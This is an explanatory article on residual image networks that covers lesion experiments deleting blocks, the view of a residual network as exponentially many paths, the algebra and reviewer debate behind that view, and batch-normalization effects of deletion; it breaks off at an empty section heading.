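# Deleting and reordering blocks in deep residual image networks, and the view of a residual network as many paths

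## Residual networks, plain networks and the puzzle of the missing layer

A residual network is a deep neural network built from blocks of layers, and each block adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. A team at Microsoft Research introduced the design for image recognition in 2015, and it let researchers train networks more than a hundred layers deep. A year later, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) reported in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* that a trained residual network keeps working when someone deletes one of its blocks, while the accuracy of an older kind of network falls to chance if it loses any layer. The result surprised them because of what most researchers then thought a layer was for.

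### Image classifiers and how they learn

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns one score for each category on a fixed list. Most of its layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often three pixels by three. Each filter slides across the input, and at every position the layer computes a weighted sum of the values underneath. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map, with high values wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. A layer with 64 filters outputs 64 feature maps, or channels, and every filter in the next layer spans all 64. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to the sums, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only what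 a single layer could.

Nearly all the evidence on deleting blocks comes from two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten equally common classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing gives an error of 90%. The version of ImageNet used in its yearly competition has 1,000 categories and about 1.28 million training images. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label them. Papers report ImageNet results as top-1 error, the share of images whose highest-scoring category is wrong, or top-5 error, the share whose true category is not among the five highest-scoring.

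Training starts from random weights. A loss function E measures how wrong the scores are on a small batch of images, and each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers E. Finding that direction takes the gradient, the derivative of E with respect to every weight, and backpropagation computes it from the output backwards. Suppose each layer simply feeds the next, so that x₁ = f₁(x₀), x₂ = f₂(x₁) and so on up to x_L. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches layer l is a product:

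∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · f_L′ · f_(L−1)′ · … · f_(l+1)′

If each layer multiplies the gradient by a factor of 0.8, only about 1/70,000 of it remains after fifty layers, and the early layers barely learn. This is the vanishing gradient problem. Factors above one cause the opposite problem, an exploding gradient.

Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, studied why gradient descent from random weights worked so badly on deep networks, and better starting weights helped fix this. The nonlinear function matters too. Older networks often used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is almost flat for large positive or negative inputs. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) explained in *Batch Normalization* that units that drift onto the flat parts pass almost no gradient to the layers below. ReLU avoids this for positive inputs, where its slope is always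 one.

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization to keep the inputs to the nonlinear function in a steady range. For each channel, it subtracts the mean over the current batch and divides by the standard deviation, then multiplies by one learned number and adds another. After training, the network replaces the batch statistics with fixed means and variances from the training data. If part of the trained network is then deleted, the remaining layers still normalize with statistics from the intact network, even if the deletion has shifted their inputs.

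### Plain networks and the limits of depth

In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. The best-known example is VGG, named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, used small 3×3 filters almost throughout and built versions with 11 to 19 layers of weights. The number of channels grows from 64 to 512 as the feature maps shrink. Error on ImageNet fell as they added layers, then levelled off at 19. Unstable gradients made it hard to start training the deeper versions, so they first trained the 11-layer version and copied some of its layers into the others. They later found that Glorot and Bengio's method for choosing starting weights made this unnecessary.

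Beyond that depth, plain networks got worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet and measured top-1 errors of 27.94% and 28.54%. On CIFAR-10 they saw the same trend from 20 layers to 56, and a plain network of 110 layers had an error above 60%. The deeper networks also did worse on the training images, so the cause cannot be overfitting, where a network fits its training images too closely to do well on new ones. A lack of capacity cannot explain the result either, because one could copy a trained 18-layer network into a deeper one, set the extra layers to pass their input through unchanged, and the deeper network would do exactly as well. Training failed to find such solutions even though they existed.

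Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause of the problem. Their plain networks used batch normalization, and the gradient sizes looked healthy when they checked them during the backward pass. Training for three times as long did not remove the problem either. They guessed that deep plain networks learn at an exponentially slow rate, and left the cause open. Many accounts do blame vanishing gradients, including Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision*, and the textbook treatment in *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026). The disagreement matters for the 2016 work because Veit and colleagues' account of why residual networks train so well starts from vanishing gradients.

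### The residual block

He and colleagues changed what they asked of each group of layers. A residual block computes

y = x + f(x)

where the residual branch f is a short run of convolutional layers, two or three in their networks, and the skip connection carries x around the branch to the addition. If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push f towards zero, which should be easier than getting several nonlinear layers to reproduce their input. An unchanged copy of x costs no extra weights, so the comparison with a plain network of the same size is a fair one.

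Skip connections reversed the effect of depth. The 18-layer residual network had a top-1 error of 27.88%, about the same as the plain 18-layer network, but the 34-layer residual network had an error of 25.03%, and networks of up to 152 layers did better still. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer residual network had an error of 6.43% in its best run. A 1,202-layer network also trained without difficulty, but its test error was higher, at 7.93%, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting on a small dataset.

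The addition works only if x and f(x) have the same shape, and this divides a residual network into stages. A stage is a run of blocks whose feature maps have the same size and number of channels. The 110-layer CIFAR-10 network has three stages of 18 blocks each. The feature maps are 32×32 with 16 channels in the first stage, 16×16 with 32 channels in the second, and 8×8 with 64 channels in the third. Each of the 54 blocks has two convolutional layers, and one layer at the start and one at the end bring the total to 110.

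The second and third stages each open with a downsampling block, which halves the width and height of the maps and doubles the number of channels. Its skip connection must make the same change in shape, so it either fills the new channels with zeros or applies a learned projection, a convolution with 1×1 filters. The skip connections in the other 52 blocks can carry their input forward unchanged.

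In the 2015 design they do not quite do so, because a ReLU follows each addition and cuts off anything negative on the main route. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, moved batch normalization and ReLU to the front of the branch. In this "pre-activation" order a branch runs batch normalization, ReLU, convolution, then the same three again, and nothing at all follows the addition. Veit and colleagues used blocks of this type on CIFAR-10. Within a stage, the output of any later block is then the output of an earlier one plus everything the branches in between have added:

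x_L = x_l + f_(l+1)(x_l) + … + f_L(x_(L−1))

Differentiating gives

∂E/∂x_l = ∂E/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l [sum of the branches])

The 1 term, which a plain network lacks, passes the gradient at x_L directly to x_l, regardless of how many blocks lie between them or how small the blocks' weights are.

He and colleagues tested the argument by changing the skip connections. When they halved both the skip connection and the branch in every block of the 110-layer network, its error on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.61% to 12.35%. Over 54 blocks, that halving multiplies the direct term by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. Switching to the pre-activation order reduced error only slightly at 110 layers, from 6.61% to 6.37%, but much more at 1,001 layers, from 7.61% to 4.92%. Batch normalization in the new position probably accounts for some of that gain, since the pre-activation networks also generalized better at similar training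 loss.

### What each layer was supposed to do

The expectation that a deep network will break when it loses one layer rests on the idea that successive layers build increasingly complex features. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) projected the activity of single feature maps in an eight-layer network back onto the pixels. Maps in the second layer responded to corners and edges, and those in the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth for whole objects. Textbooks such as *Learning to Play* (2026) still describe layers this way.

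Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, named this the representation view and traced it to Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 work on vision. They also described what it predicts when a layer is removed. If the tenth layer builds its features from the ninth layer's, then removing the ninth leaves the tenth with the eighth layer's output, which its weights were never fitted to. The tenth layer's output is then wrong, the next layer's is worse, and the classifier should perform near chance.

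The prediction assumes a strong form of the view, in which every layer computes a new level of features. Greff and colleagues point out that a feature hierarchy doesn't require this. A network could use many layers to compute one level of features, and losing one of those layers might then do little harm.

Testing how far the layers of a trained network depend on one another requires a lesion experiment, which removes part of the network and measures the error without retraining. Zeiler and Fergus had earlier removed two middle layers from a well-known eight-layer network, and its top-1 error on ImageNet rose only from 40.5% to 45.4%. But they retrained the smaller network from scratch, so the remaining layers could adapt. Experiments of this kind measure how much depth a task needs and leave the question of dependence open.

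### The first lesions, on highway networks

The first lesion results on very deep networks came from a close relative of the residual network. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had introduced a layer that computes

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

Here H is an ordinary layer, and T is a learned gate with values between 0 and 1 that depend on the input. The layer copies its input when T is 0 and behaves like a layer of a plain network when T is 1. The formula equals x + T(x) · (H(x) − x), which is a residual block whose branch, H(x) − x, is scaled by the gate.

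The gates start out mostly shut, so an untrained highway network mostly copies its input. In *Training Very Deep Networks*, Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015) asked whether training changes this or whether the trained network still behaves like a much shallower one. They took two trained 50-layer networks, one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one for CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. Both networks were fully connected rather than convolutional, meaning that every unit in a layer connected to every unit in the layer before. They forced all the gates of one layer shut, measured performance on the full training set, and repeated this for each layer.

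On MNIST, error rose sharply when they removed one of the early layers, but removing one of layers 15 to 45 made almost no difference. They estimated that about 60% of the layers contributed nothing to the result. On CIFAR-100, removing any one of roughly the first 40 layers noticeably hurt performance.

The MNIST result already contradicts the idea that every layer adds a new step, but for a trivial reason. A layer whose gates stay shut only copies its input, so removing it changes nothing, and Srivastava and colleagues themselves concluded that an easy task leaves unneeded layers idle. The CIFAR-100 network is more interesting because most of its layers were doing something. Greff and colleagues, the same three researchers, later stressed how mild the damage was, with performance always far above guessing. The layers can have mattered even though the network still worked after losing one.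 Since the measurements used only training images, they don't directly show how a damaged network handles new ones.

A residual block has no gate, and its branch always adds something unless training drives the branch's output to zero. So the highway results did not show what would happen to a residual network, let alone a convolutional one with 54 blocks.

In 2016, Veit and colleagues asked whether the parts of a residual network have enough redundancy to behave like an ensemble, or whether they depend on one another as the layers of a plain network do. An ensemble is a set of models, each usable by itself, whose outputs are combined, usually by averaging. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, got a top-5 error of 16.5% on ImageNet's validation images with a single network and 15.3% with five together. Such gains shrink as the ensemble grows, and removing one model from a large ensemble does little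 harm because no model depends on another's output. The blocks of a residual network seem to fit this description poorly, since they are trained together and each works on the output of the blocks before it.

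## Rewriting a residual network as many paths

The blocks of a residual network make poor ensemble members, but the network can also be divided into the routes that data can take from input to output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) divided it this way in *Residual Networks are Exponential Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, the first version of their paper. At each block, a route either enters the residual branch or takes the skip connection past it. They called this the unraveled view, and it led them to hypothesize that a residual network is a very large ensemble. Nobody disputes the rewriting, which needs only substitution, but reviewers and later researchers have disputed whether the network's output is a combination of what the separate routes compute.

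### Three blocks, eight paths

Take a network of three blocks, and leave out the layers before the first block and the classifier after the last. Write y₀ for the input and y₁, y₂ and y₃ for the outputs of the three blocks. The definition of a residual block gives

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Substituting y₁ + f₂(y₁) for y₂ in both places gives

y₃ = [y₁ + f₂(y₁)] + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

Now y₁ occurs four times. Replacing it each time with y₀ + f₁(y₀) gives

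y₃ = [y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))] + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The input y₀ occurs eight times, and each occurrence marks the start of a path. The first y₀ in the formula is outside every branch, so it reaches the output through skip connections alone. The last one is nested inside all three branches, so it goes through f₁, then f₂, then f₃. A tree diagram of the formula has four copies of f₁, two of f₂ and one of f₃. All copies of a branch have the same weights, and the tree computes the same function as the original network.

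Veit and colleagues label each path with a binary code, b₁b₂b₃, where bᵢ is 1 if the path enters block i's branch and 0 if it skips it.

| Branches entered | Codes | Number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 1 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 3 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 3 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 |

Adding a block doubles the number of paths, because each existing path can continue through either the block's residual branch or its skip connection. A network of n blocks therefore has 2ⁿ paths.

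The many-paths description needs a small correction at downsampling blocks, where even the skip connections change the data, but the number of paths stays the same. Kaiming He and colleagues noted that their own formulas do not hold exactly at these blocks, but they expected little effect because there are so few of them.

Rewriting a plain three-layer network in the same way gives y₃ = f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))). The input appears once, and the only path has code 111, because the network has no skip connections.

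A layer in a plain network receives data that has come by a single route, whereas the input to block i of a residual network mixes data from 2^(i−1) routes. Veit and colleagues argued that a residual network therefore cannot strictly follow the classical feature hierarchy, in which each layer depends only on the layer before it. That goes a little far, because block i still receives only y_(i−1). The residual network differs in that this input is a running total to which all the earlier blocks have added something.

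### How long the paths are

The length of a path is the number of branches it enters, which is the number of ones in its code. A path of length k enters k of the n blocks, so the number of such paths is

C(n, k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!)

Dividing the number of paths of length k by the total number of paths, 2ⁿ, gives the binomial distribution that also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a fair coin. Each branch lies on half of the paths, so the mean length is n/2. The standard deviation is √n/2, which grows much more slowly than the mean, so nearly all paths in a deep network have close to half the maximum length.

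The CIFAR-10 network that Veit and colleagues studied has 54 blocks and about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths. One path skips every branch, 54 enter exactly one branch each, and one enters them all. The paths enter 27 branches on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.7. Veit and colleagues reported that more than 95% of the paths enter 19 to 35 branches, and the share calculated from the binomial formula is about 98%.

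The ImageNet network has 200 layers in 66 blocks, with three convolutional layers in each branch. It has about 7 × 10¹⁹ paths, with a mean length of 33 blocks and a standard deviation of about 4. Roughly 96% of the paths go through 25 to 41 blocks.

These typical paths are much deeper than the deepest VGG network, which has 19 layers. A path through 27 blocks of the CIFAR-10 network crosses 54 convolutional layers, and a path through 33 blocks of the ImageNet network crosses 99. The phrase "relatively shallow" in the title is based on a separate measurement of how much gradient reaches the input along paths of each length.

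Fischer and Pitts (2026), in *The Effective Depth Paradox*, still use the plain average of path lengths to measure a network's "effective depth", counted in layers. A residual block with two convolutional layers has one path of length 2 and one of length 0, so its effective depth is 1, while two layers without a skip connection have an effective depth of 2. For a whole residual network, they take the midpoint between the shortest and longest path lengths. They call this an approximation, but it equals the average over all paths, because each residual branch lies on half of them.

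Fischer and Pitts trained eight networks on CIFAR-10: four VGG networks, three residual networks and GoogLeNet, whose layers split into parallel branches. Accuracy correlated with effective depth, which averages over paths, at 0.93 and with the number of layers at 0.94. Effective depth therefore predicted accuracy no better than the number of layers did, though they acknowledge that eight networks from three families are too few to separate the two measures.

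### Why the outputs of the paths do not add up

The eight paths would be eight separate contributions to the output if the branches were linear. Suppose each branch only multiplies its input by a matrix, so that f_i(x) = A_i x. Then

y₃ = (I + A₃)(I + A₂)(I + A₁) y₀

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Multiplying out gives

y₃ = (I + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₂A₁ + A₃A₁ + A₃A₂ + A₃A₂A₁) y₀

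Each of the eight terms corresponds to one binary code. For instance, A₃A₁ is the path 101. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote out this sum for any depth and pointed out that one can compute the matrix for a single path and use its size as a measure of the path's importance.

Real branches contain ReLUs, and applying a ReLU to a sum can give a different result from applying it to each term and then adding. If a unit receives 3 from one path and −2 from another, applying the ReLU to their sum gives 1, but applying it to each input separately gives 3 and 0, which sum to 3. Batch normalization causes a similar problem even without the ReLU, because it adds a constant. Splitting the input into four parts and normalizing each separately adds that constant four times instead of once.

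The last term of the three-block expansion has exactly this form. One cannot divide

f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

into what f₃ would do to y₀ alone, to the output of f₁ alone and to the output of f₂ alone. All that remains of the forward sum is

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₂)

This sum has four terms. For n blocks it has n + 1, one for the input and one for each block. He and colleagues had already written down this sum for pre-activation networks. For 54 blocks it has 55 terms instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁶, and each block's term depends on the output of every block before it.

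Two of the six reviewers of Veit and colleagues' paper for NIPS 2016 (the conference now called NeurIPS) raised this objection in their published reviews. One wrote that the unraveled view is mathematically accurate only for linear branches. With nonlinear branches, this reviewer counted only i + 1 paths at layer i, so the number grows linearly with depth. The other concluded that the three-block expansion could at best be read as a combination of four models.

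Chen and colleagues also count the forward terms, whose number grows linearly with depth. They add that even these terms mix again if a nonlinear step, such as normalization, comes between the last block and the class scores.

The output can be split into 2ⁿ pieces, but usually with a remainder. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models, which also consist of residual blocks. It uses jets, which are Taylor expansions that stop after a few terms. Instead of applying a nonlinear function to a sum, the method expands the function around each part of the sum and takes a weighted average of the expansions. Adding more terms to the expansions does not necessarily shrink the remainder.

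For ReLU the remainder can be zero. In the unit that receives 3 and −2, the ReLU has slope 1 around 3, so the expansion there gives 3 + 1 × (−2) = 1, which is the correct output. Around −2 the slope is 0, and the expansion gives 0. A weight of 1 on the first expansion and 0 on the second therefore reproduces the unit exactly. If the inputs were 2 and −3, the total would be negative and the weights would have to be swapped. The correct weights depend on the sign of the total, which depends on what the other routes deliver, so they can't be chosen from one route alone.

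### The gradient is an exact sum over paths

The reviewer who counted four models also noticed that the gradient does have the form of a sum over exponentially many paths. This is because the derivative of any smooth function at a given point is a linear map, even when the function is nonlinear.

Let J_i be the matrix of derivatives of branch f_i, evaluated at the input that block i actually receives, y_(i−1). Differentiating y_i = y_(i−1) + f_i(y_(i−1)) gives I + J_i, and by the chain rule

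∂y₃/∂y₀ = (I + J₃)(I + J₂)(I + J₁)

= I + J₁ + J₂ + J₃ + J₂J₁ + J₃J₁ + J₃J₂ + J₃J₂J₁

Expanding the product for n blocks gives 2ⁿ terms, one for each binary code, and their sum is the exact derivative. In each term, a block contributes either I, for the skip connection, or J_i, for the branch. In a downsampling block, the matrix of the skip connection replaces I. A plain network with three blocks has only the term J₃J₂J₁.

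The gradient formula of He and colleagues is a coarser version of this expansion. Its direct term, 1, is the path 000, and its other term is the sum of the remaining 2ⁿ − 1 paths.

Even so, a term of this sum is not the gradient of a smaller network that could be run separately. For example, J₃J₁ is the term for the path that skips block 2, but J₃ is the derivative of f₃ at y₂, which includes the output of block 2. Without block 2, the third block would receive y₀ + f₁(y₀), which could switch some of its ReLUs on or off and change its derivative. The value of J₃J₁ therefore depends on what block 2 computed in the forward pass, even though the path skips block 2 in the backward pass. Chen and colleagues (2026) derive the 2ⁿ gradient terms and also deny that they are independent routes through the nonlinear network.

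Veit and colleagues' gradient measurements fit this description. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole network and chose between branch and skip connection only during the backward pass, which picks out single terms of the expanded product. Their path count is therefore exact for the gradients they measured, but it is less informative about how the network turns an image into a prediction.

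### Multiplicity, and the change of title

In the first version of their paper, Veit and colleagues proposed multiplicity as a third dimension of a network, beside width and depth. They defined it as the size of the implicit ensemble, which is the number of paths through the network. Multiplicity is 1 for a plain network of any depth and 2ⁿ for a residual network with n blocks.

Another NIPS reviewer questioned this with an analogy from school algebra. Multiplying out

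(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) … (1 + x_n)

produces 2ⁿ terms, while x₁x₂…x_n is a single term. Yet there are few meaningful senses in which the first expression is exponentially more complex than the second, and it is hard to see what the long form adds. The reviewer admitted that the analogy is imperfect, because a network composes functions and does not just multiply numbers. It still identifies a real gap in the argument: the number of terms in a formula depends on how one writes it, so a large count cannot by itself make something an ensemble.

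The count also depends on what one treats as a step. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, followed paths from unit to unit instead of from block to block, in a fully connected network with ReLUs and skip connections. At this level the forward output is an exact sum over paths:

Y = Σ (input value) × (gate) × (product of the weights along the path)

The gate is 1 if every ReLU on the path is on, and 0 otherwise. Plain networks also have a formula of this kind, which Littwin and Wolf took from earlier work. A plain network with three hidden layers of 100 units and one output has a million such paths from each input value, but only one path if we count whole layers instead of individual units.

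Counting paths by units instead of blocks also raises their average length. Each layer that a path enters offers a choice of units, which adds more to the count of long paths than of short ones. By Littwin and Wolf's formula, a residual network of 54 layers with 64 units each has an average path length of about 53, while counting by blocks gives an average close to half the depth. Both averages are correct, but they don't measure how much each path matters to the prediction.

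The paths in their exact sum aren't separate models either. Whether a ReLU is on depends on its total input, so the signal from one path can switch another path on or off. Littwin and Wolf found the ensemble view useful for studying the loss, but described it as "not a real ensemble due to obvious dependencies".

The submitted paper also did not define "ensemble". The reviewer who had counted four models supposed that Veit and colleagues meant something like bagging, in which each model trains on a different random sample of the data and any subset of the models is also a reasonable ensemble. Another reviewer noted that models in a traditional ensemble usually train independently, whereas the paths of a residual network share their weights and train together. In the 54-block network, 2⁵³ paths share any given branch.

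Networks that share weights can still have a useful link to ensembles. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, also involves exponentially many networks with common weights. The reviewer who brought up bagging recalled a theorem about dropout by Hinton and colleagues. It applies to a network with one layer of N hidden units and a softmax output, which turns scores into probabilities. A single run of the averaged network then gives exactly the geometric mean of the predictions of all 2^N possible networks, up to rescaling. In that case, both the members of the ensemble and the way their predictions combine are known. The reviewer suggested that a similar result might strengthen the link between residual networks and ensembles, because the unraveled view had identified paths without explaining how their predictions combine.

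This reviewer considered the claim that residual networks are exponential ensembles unproven, but thought the experiments supported the weaker claim that they "behave like exponential ensembles". Another asked for less assertive conclusions because the ensemble view is just one more way to interpret the computation. Veit and colleagues changed the title to *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* and thanked the reviewers for suggesting it. The algebra supports the original claim, that residual networks are exponential ensembles, only when the branches are linear. The published title drops "exponential" and describes how the networks behave, which experiments can test by deleting and reordering blocks.

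Papers continued to make the stronger claim after the title was dropped. In September 2016, *Multi-Residual Networks* repeated the count of 2ⁿ paths and called a residual network a very large implicit ensemble. A year after the reviews, *MDNet* (2017), on a network for medical image diagnosis, still described a residual network as an ensemble of 2ⁿ relatively shallow networks. However, its own design let the classifier weight information from different residual blocks separately, which is a much smaller decomposition because a network with 2ⁿ paths has only n blocks. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) called the path view "structural rather than functional" and measured the joint effects of blocks instead.

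### The Residual Expansion Theorem

The Residual Expansion Theorem, from 2025, partly provides what the reviewer had asked for. It gives an explicit formula for the forward output of a nonlinear residual network as a sum that grows with depth. The formula comes from multiplying every branch by a number λ, so that a block computes x + λf(x), and then grouping the terms of the output by powers of λ. An ordinary residual network has λ = 1.

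Two blocks are enough to see how it works. The output of the first is y₀ + λf₁(y₀), and the second adds λf₂(y₀ + λf₁(y₀)). If λ is small, f₂ receives an input only slightly different from y₀, and a Taylor expansion gives

f₂(y₀ + λf₁(y₀)) = f₂(y₀) + λ f₂′(y₀) f₁(y₀) + …

where f₂′(y₀) is the matrix of derivatives of f₂ at y₀. Doing the same for n blocks gives, to second order,

y_n = y₀ + λ Σ_i f_i(y₀) + λ² Σ_(j<i) f_i′(y₀) f_j(y₀) + terms in λ³ and above

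If the classifier at the end is linear, it acts on each term separately, and the class scores divide in the same way.

The term without λ is the network with every branch skipped. The first-order terms apply each branch directly to y₀, as if its block were the only one in the network, so they are the outputs of the n paths of length one. The second order has one term for every pair of blocks. For 54 blocks that makes 1,431 terms, which is also the number of paths of length two. The number of terms of order k grows roughly as nᵏ/k!. The researchers who proved the theorem used this growth to explain why very deep residual networks need either normalization or branches scaled down during training.

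There are as many second-order terms as paths of length two, but the terms are not what the paths would compute. A path through block 1 and then block 2 would compute f₂(f₁(y₀)). The corresponding term in the theorem is f₂′(y₀) f₁(y₀), which approximates how much the output of f₂ changes when f₁(y₀) is added to its input y₀.

A small example separates the two. Let y₀ be a single number z, let f₁ return a number a, and let f₂ square its input. The two-block network then computes

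z + λa + λ(z + λa)² = z + λ(a + z²) + 2λ²za + λ³a²

The path through both branches, run separately, would compute a². The second-order term is instead 2za, which depends on both a, the output of f₁, and the original z from the skip connection. The quantity a² appears only at third order, although the network has just two blocks. From third order on, the terms also involve second and higher derivatives of the branches, and the number of terms no longer matches the number of paths.

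A Taylor expansion also requires smooth functions, but a ReLU has a corner at zero. As long as adding the branches does not switch any ReLU on or off, each branch acts as a linear function plus a constant, and its higher derivatives are zero. Once a ReLU switches, the derivative at y₀ no longer describes what the branch does.

The researchers said their formula verified the ensemble view and proved that adding depth is mathematically equivalent to enlarging the ensemble. The formula does prove more than the path count does, because it describes the forward output, allows nonlinear branches, and shows how the number of terms grows with depth. However, it does not show that the terms can work as separate models, as the members of an ensemble do. The term f_i′(y₀) f_j(y₀) corrects the output of branch i, and there is no reason to expect it to classify images without that output.

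The terms also share weights. A 54-block network has 1,431 second-order terms, and each branch appears in 53 of them as well as in its own first-order term, so changing one branch changes all of these terms. Averaging helps a conventional ensemble because its members make partly different mistakes. The expansion does not show what mistakes its terms would make or whether those mistakes would differ.

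The ensemble interpretation fits best when λ is small, because the output is then close to that of the base network plus n separate contributions, and removing a block mainly removes one of them. In a trained network with λ = 1, the accuracy of this approximation depends on how large the branches' outputs are and how strongly each branch responds to the others.

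## Deleting blocks from trained networks

The algebra does not determine how strongly the blocks of a trained network depend on one another. Veit and colleagues measured this with lesion experiments, which became their main evidence that residual networks behave like ensembles.

### One block at a time

Veit, Wilber and Belongie deleted blocks from two trained residual networks, a 54-block network for CIFAR-10 and a 66-block network for ImageNet. They used the standard data augmentation and learning rates of He and colleagues, and did nothing during training to prepare the networks for losing blocks. To delete block i, they removed only its residual branch, so that the block passed its input on unchanged (y_i = y_(i−1)), except that downsampling blocks kept the learned projection in their skip connection. All the other weights kept their trained values. They deleted each block in turn, always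 starting from the intact network, and measured the error on test images.

For comparison, Veit and his co-authors trained a plain 15-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10. In an ordinary VGG, removing a layer that changes the number of channels would leave the next layer with the wrong number of inputs, so they gave every layer 128 channels, which made all of them removable.

Removing any one layer from the VGG network reduced its performance to chance, which Greff and colleagues give as an error of around 90%. Deleting either of the residual network's two downsampling blocks raised its error modestly, and deleting any one of the other 52 blocks made no noticeable difference.

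"Noticeable" is a loose standard here, because Veit and colleagues published the result as a graph, without a table of exact numbers. The graph's error axis runs from 0 to 1, so a rise of one percentage point is hard to see. They report an error of 6.10% for an intact network of this design, so one extra point would mean about a sixth more mistakes.

The ImageNet evidence is also a single graph, which plots top-1 error after deleting each block of the 200-layer network. It looks much like the CIFAR-10 graph, except that deleting downsampling blocks raises the error more. Veit and his co-authors did not delete layers from a VGG network on ImageNet, so the evidence for the contrast between plain and residual networks comes only from CIFAR-10.

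Deleting a downsampling block probably does more damage because the next block then receives only the output of the projection, which was trained together with the missing branch. When an ordinary block is deleted, the next block still receives the deleted block's complete input. *Deep Pyramidal Residual Networks* (2016) describes the drop in performance from deleting downsampling blocks as "a large margin", whereas Veit and his co-authors had called it modest. The network it proposed spreads the change in width across all the blocks by adding a few channels at each one, instead of doubling the channels at two or three.

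### A deleted layer and a deleted branch

When a block is deleted from a residual network, or a layer from VGG, the next block or layer receives the deleted part's input instead of its output. In the residual network, the next block received that input throughout training as one of the two terms in a sum, whereas a VGG layer never received the output of the layer two places back.

The layer could make little use of that output, even if it contained all the information the layer needs, because the order of the channels in a plain network is arbitrary. Shuffling the 128 channels of any layer and rearranging the next layer's weights to match would leave the predictions unchanged. Nothing in training gives channel 7 of one layer the same meaning as channel 7 of the next. Within a stage of a residual network, the addition links the meanings of same-numbered channels, because it adds each branch's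 changes to the same channels that the skip connection carries.

One can also write a VGG layer f(x) as x + (f(x) − x), which has the form of a residual block. Removing the layer deletes the term f(x) − x, but nothing in training encouraged the network to work without this term. The VGG result therefore shows that a plain network fails when a layer is missing. It is weaker evidence on whether VGG's layers matter more than the blocks of a residual network, because the plain network has no identity connection that would remain after the deletion.

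A fairer comparison with deleting a VGG layer would damage the skip connection too. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports a similar test on ImageNet. The researchers set a share of the features to zero at the entrance to each of the four stages of ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers, so neither the branch nor the skip connection could pass them on. This lowered accuracy significantly in the early stages. A large vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention layers in place of most convolutions, tolerated losing up to a quarter of the features entering a block. Transformers also have skip connections, so the difference must come from something else. Veit and his co-authors measured resilience to losing what a branch adds, but a residual network can still be fragile when the running total itself is damaged.

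### Stale statistics and missing offsets

Deleting a branch also creates a mismatch in batch normalization, because the remaining layers still use statistics recorded in the intact network. Some of the added error could therefore come only from wrongly scaled activations. One could check this by recomputing the statistics on training images after the deletion, without changing any weights.

Veit and colleagues report no such check. The nearest evidence comes from pruning, in which engineers remove weights to make a network smaller. *PERP* (2023), on retraining pruned networks, cites a 2020 finding that recalibrating the statistics after pruning improves generalization, and compares recalibration with other light forms of retraining on ResNet-50. That kind of pruning removes weights throughout the network, so the finding does not directly apply to deleting a block. Recalibration would have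 the most to correct where the inputs shift most, which means after many deletions, or in the VGG network if its layers were normalized. It could not restore the meaning of VGG's channels, but it might raise the network's accuracy above chance.

When a single block is deleted from a residual network, the mismatch between the inputs later blocks receive and those they were trained on cannot be large. A NIPS reviewer of Veit and colleagues' paper explained why this is surprising. A block could add the same constant vector to every image's features. Training would not prevent this, because later blocks could learn to work with the shifted inputs. Deleting the block would then remove the shift and give later blocks inputs outside the range they had learned to handle. Since the deletions did so little harm, the blocks evidently add no large constant. The reviewer asked for an explanation, and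 wondered whether batch normalization, ReLU or something more general was responsible.

Removing most of a branch can do more damage than removing all of it. Mobahi and Bartlett (2026), in *Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)*, compress ResNet-50 by removing individual units and sometimes whole branches. If they remove most of a branch's inner units, its final normalization step still adds a fixed offset, which nothing balances any longer. The offset shifts the features that follow, and ReLU can then permanently discard information. They avoid this by removing the entire branch once it has little left to contribute.

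### Other ImageNet networks

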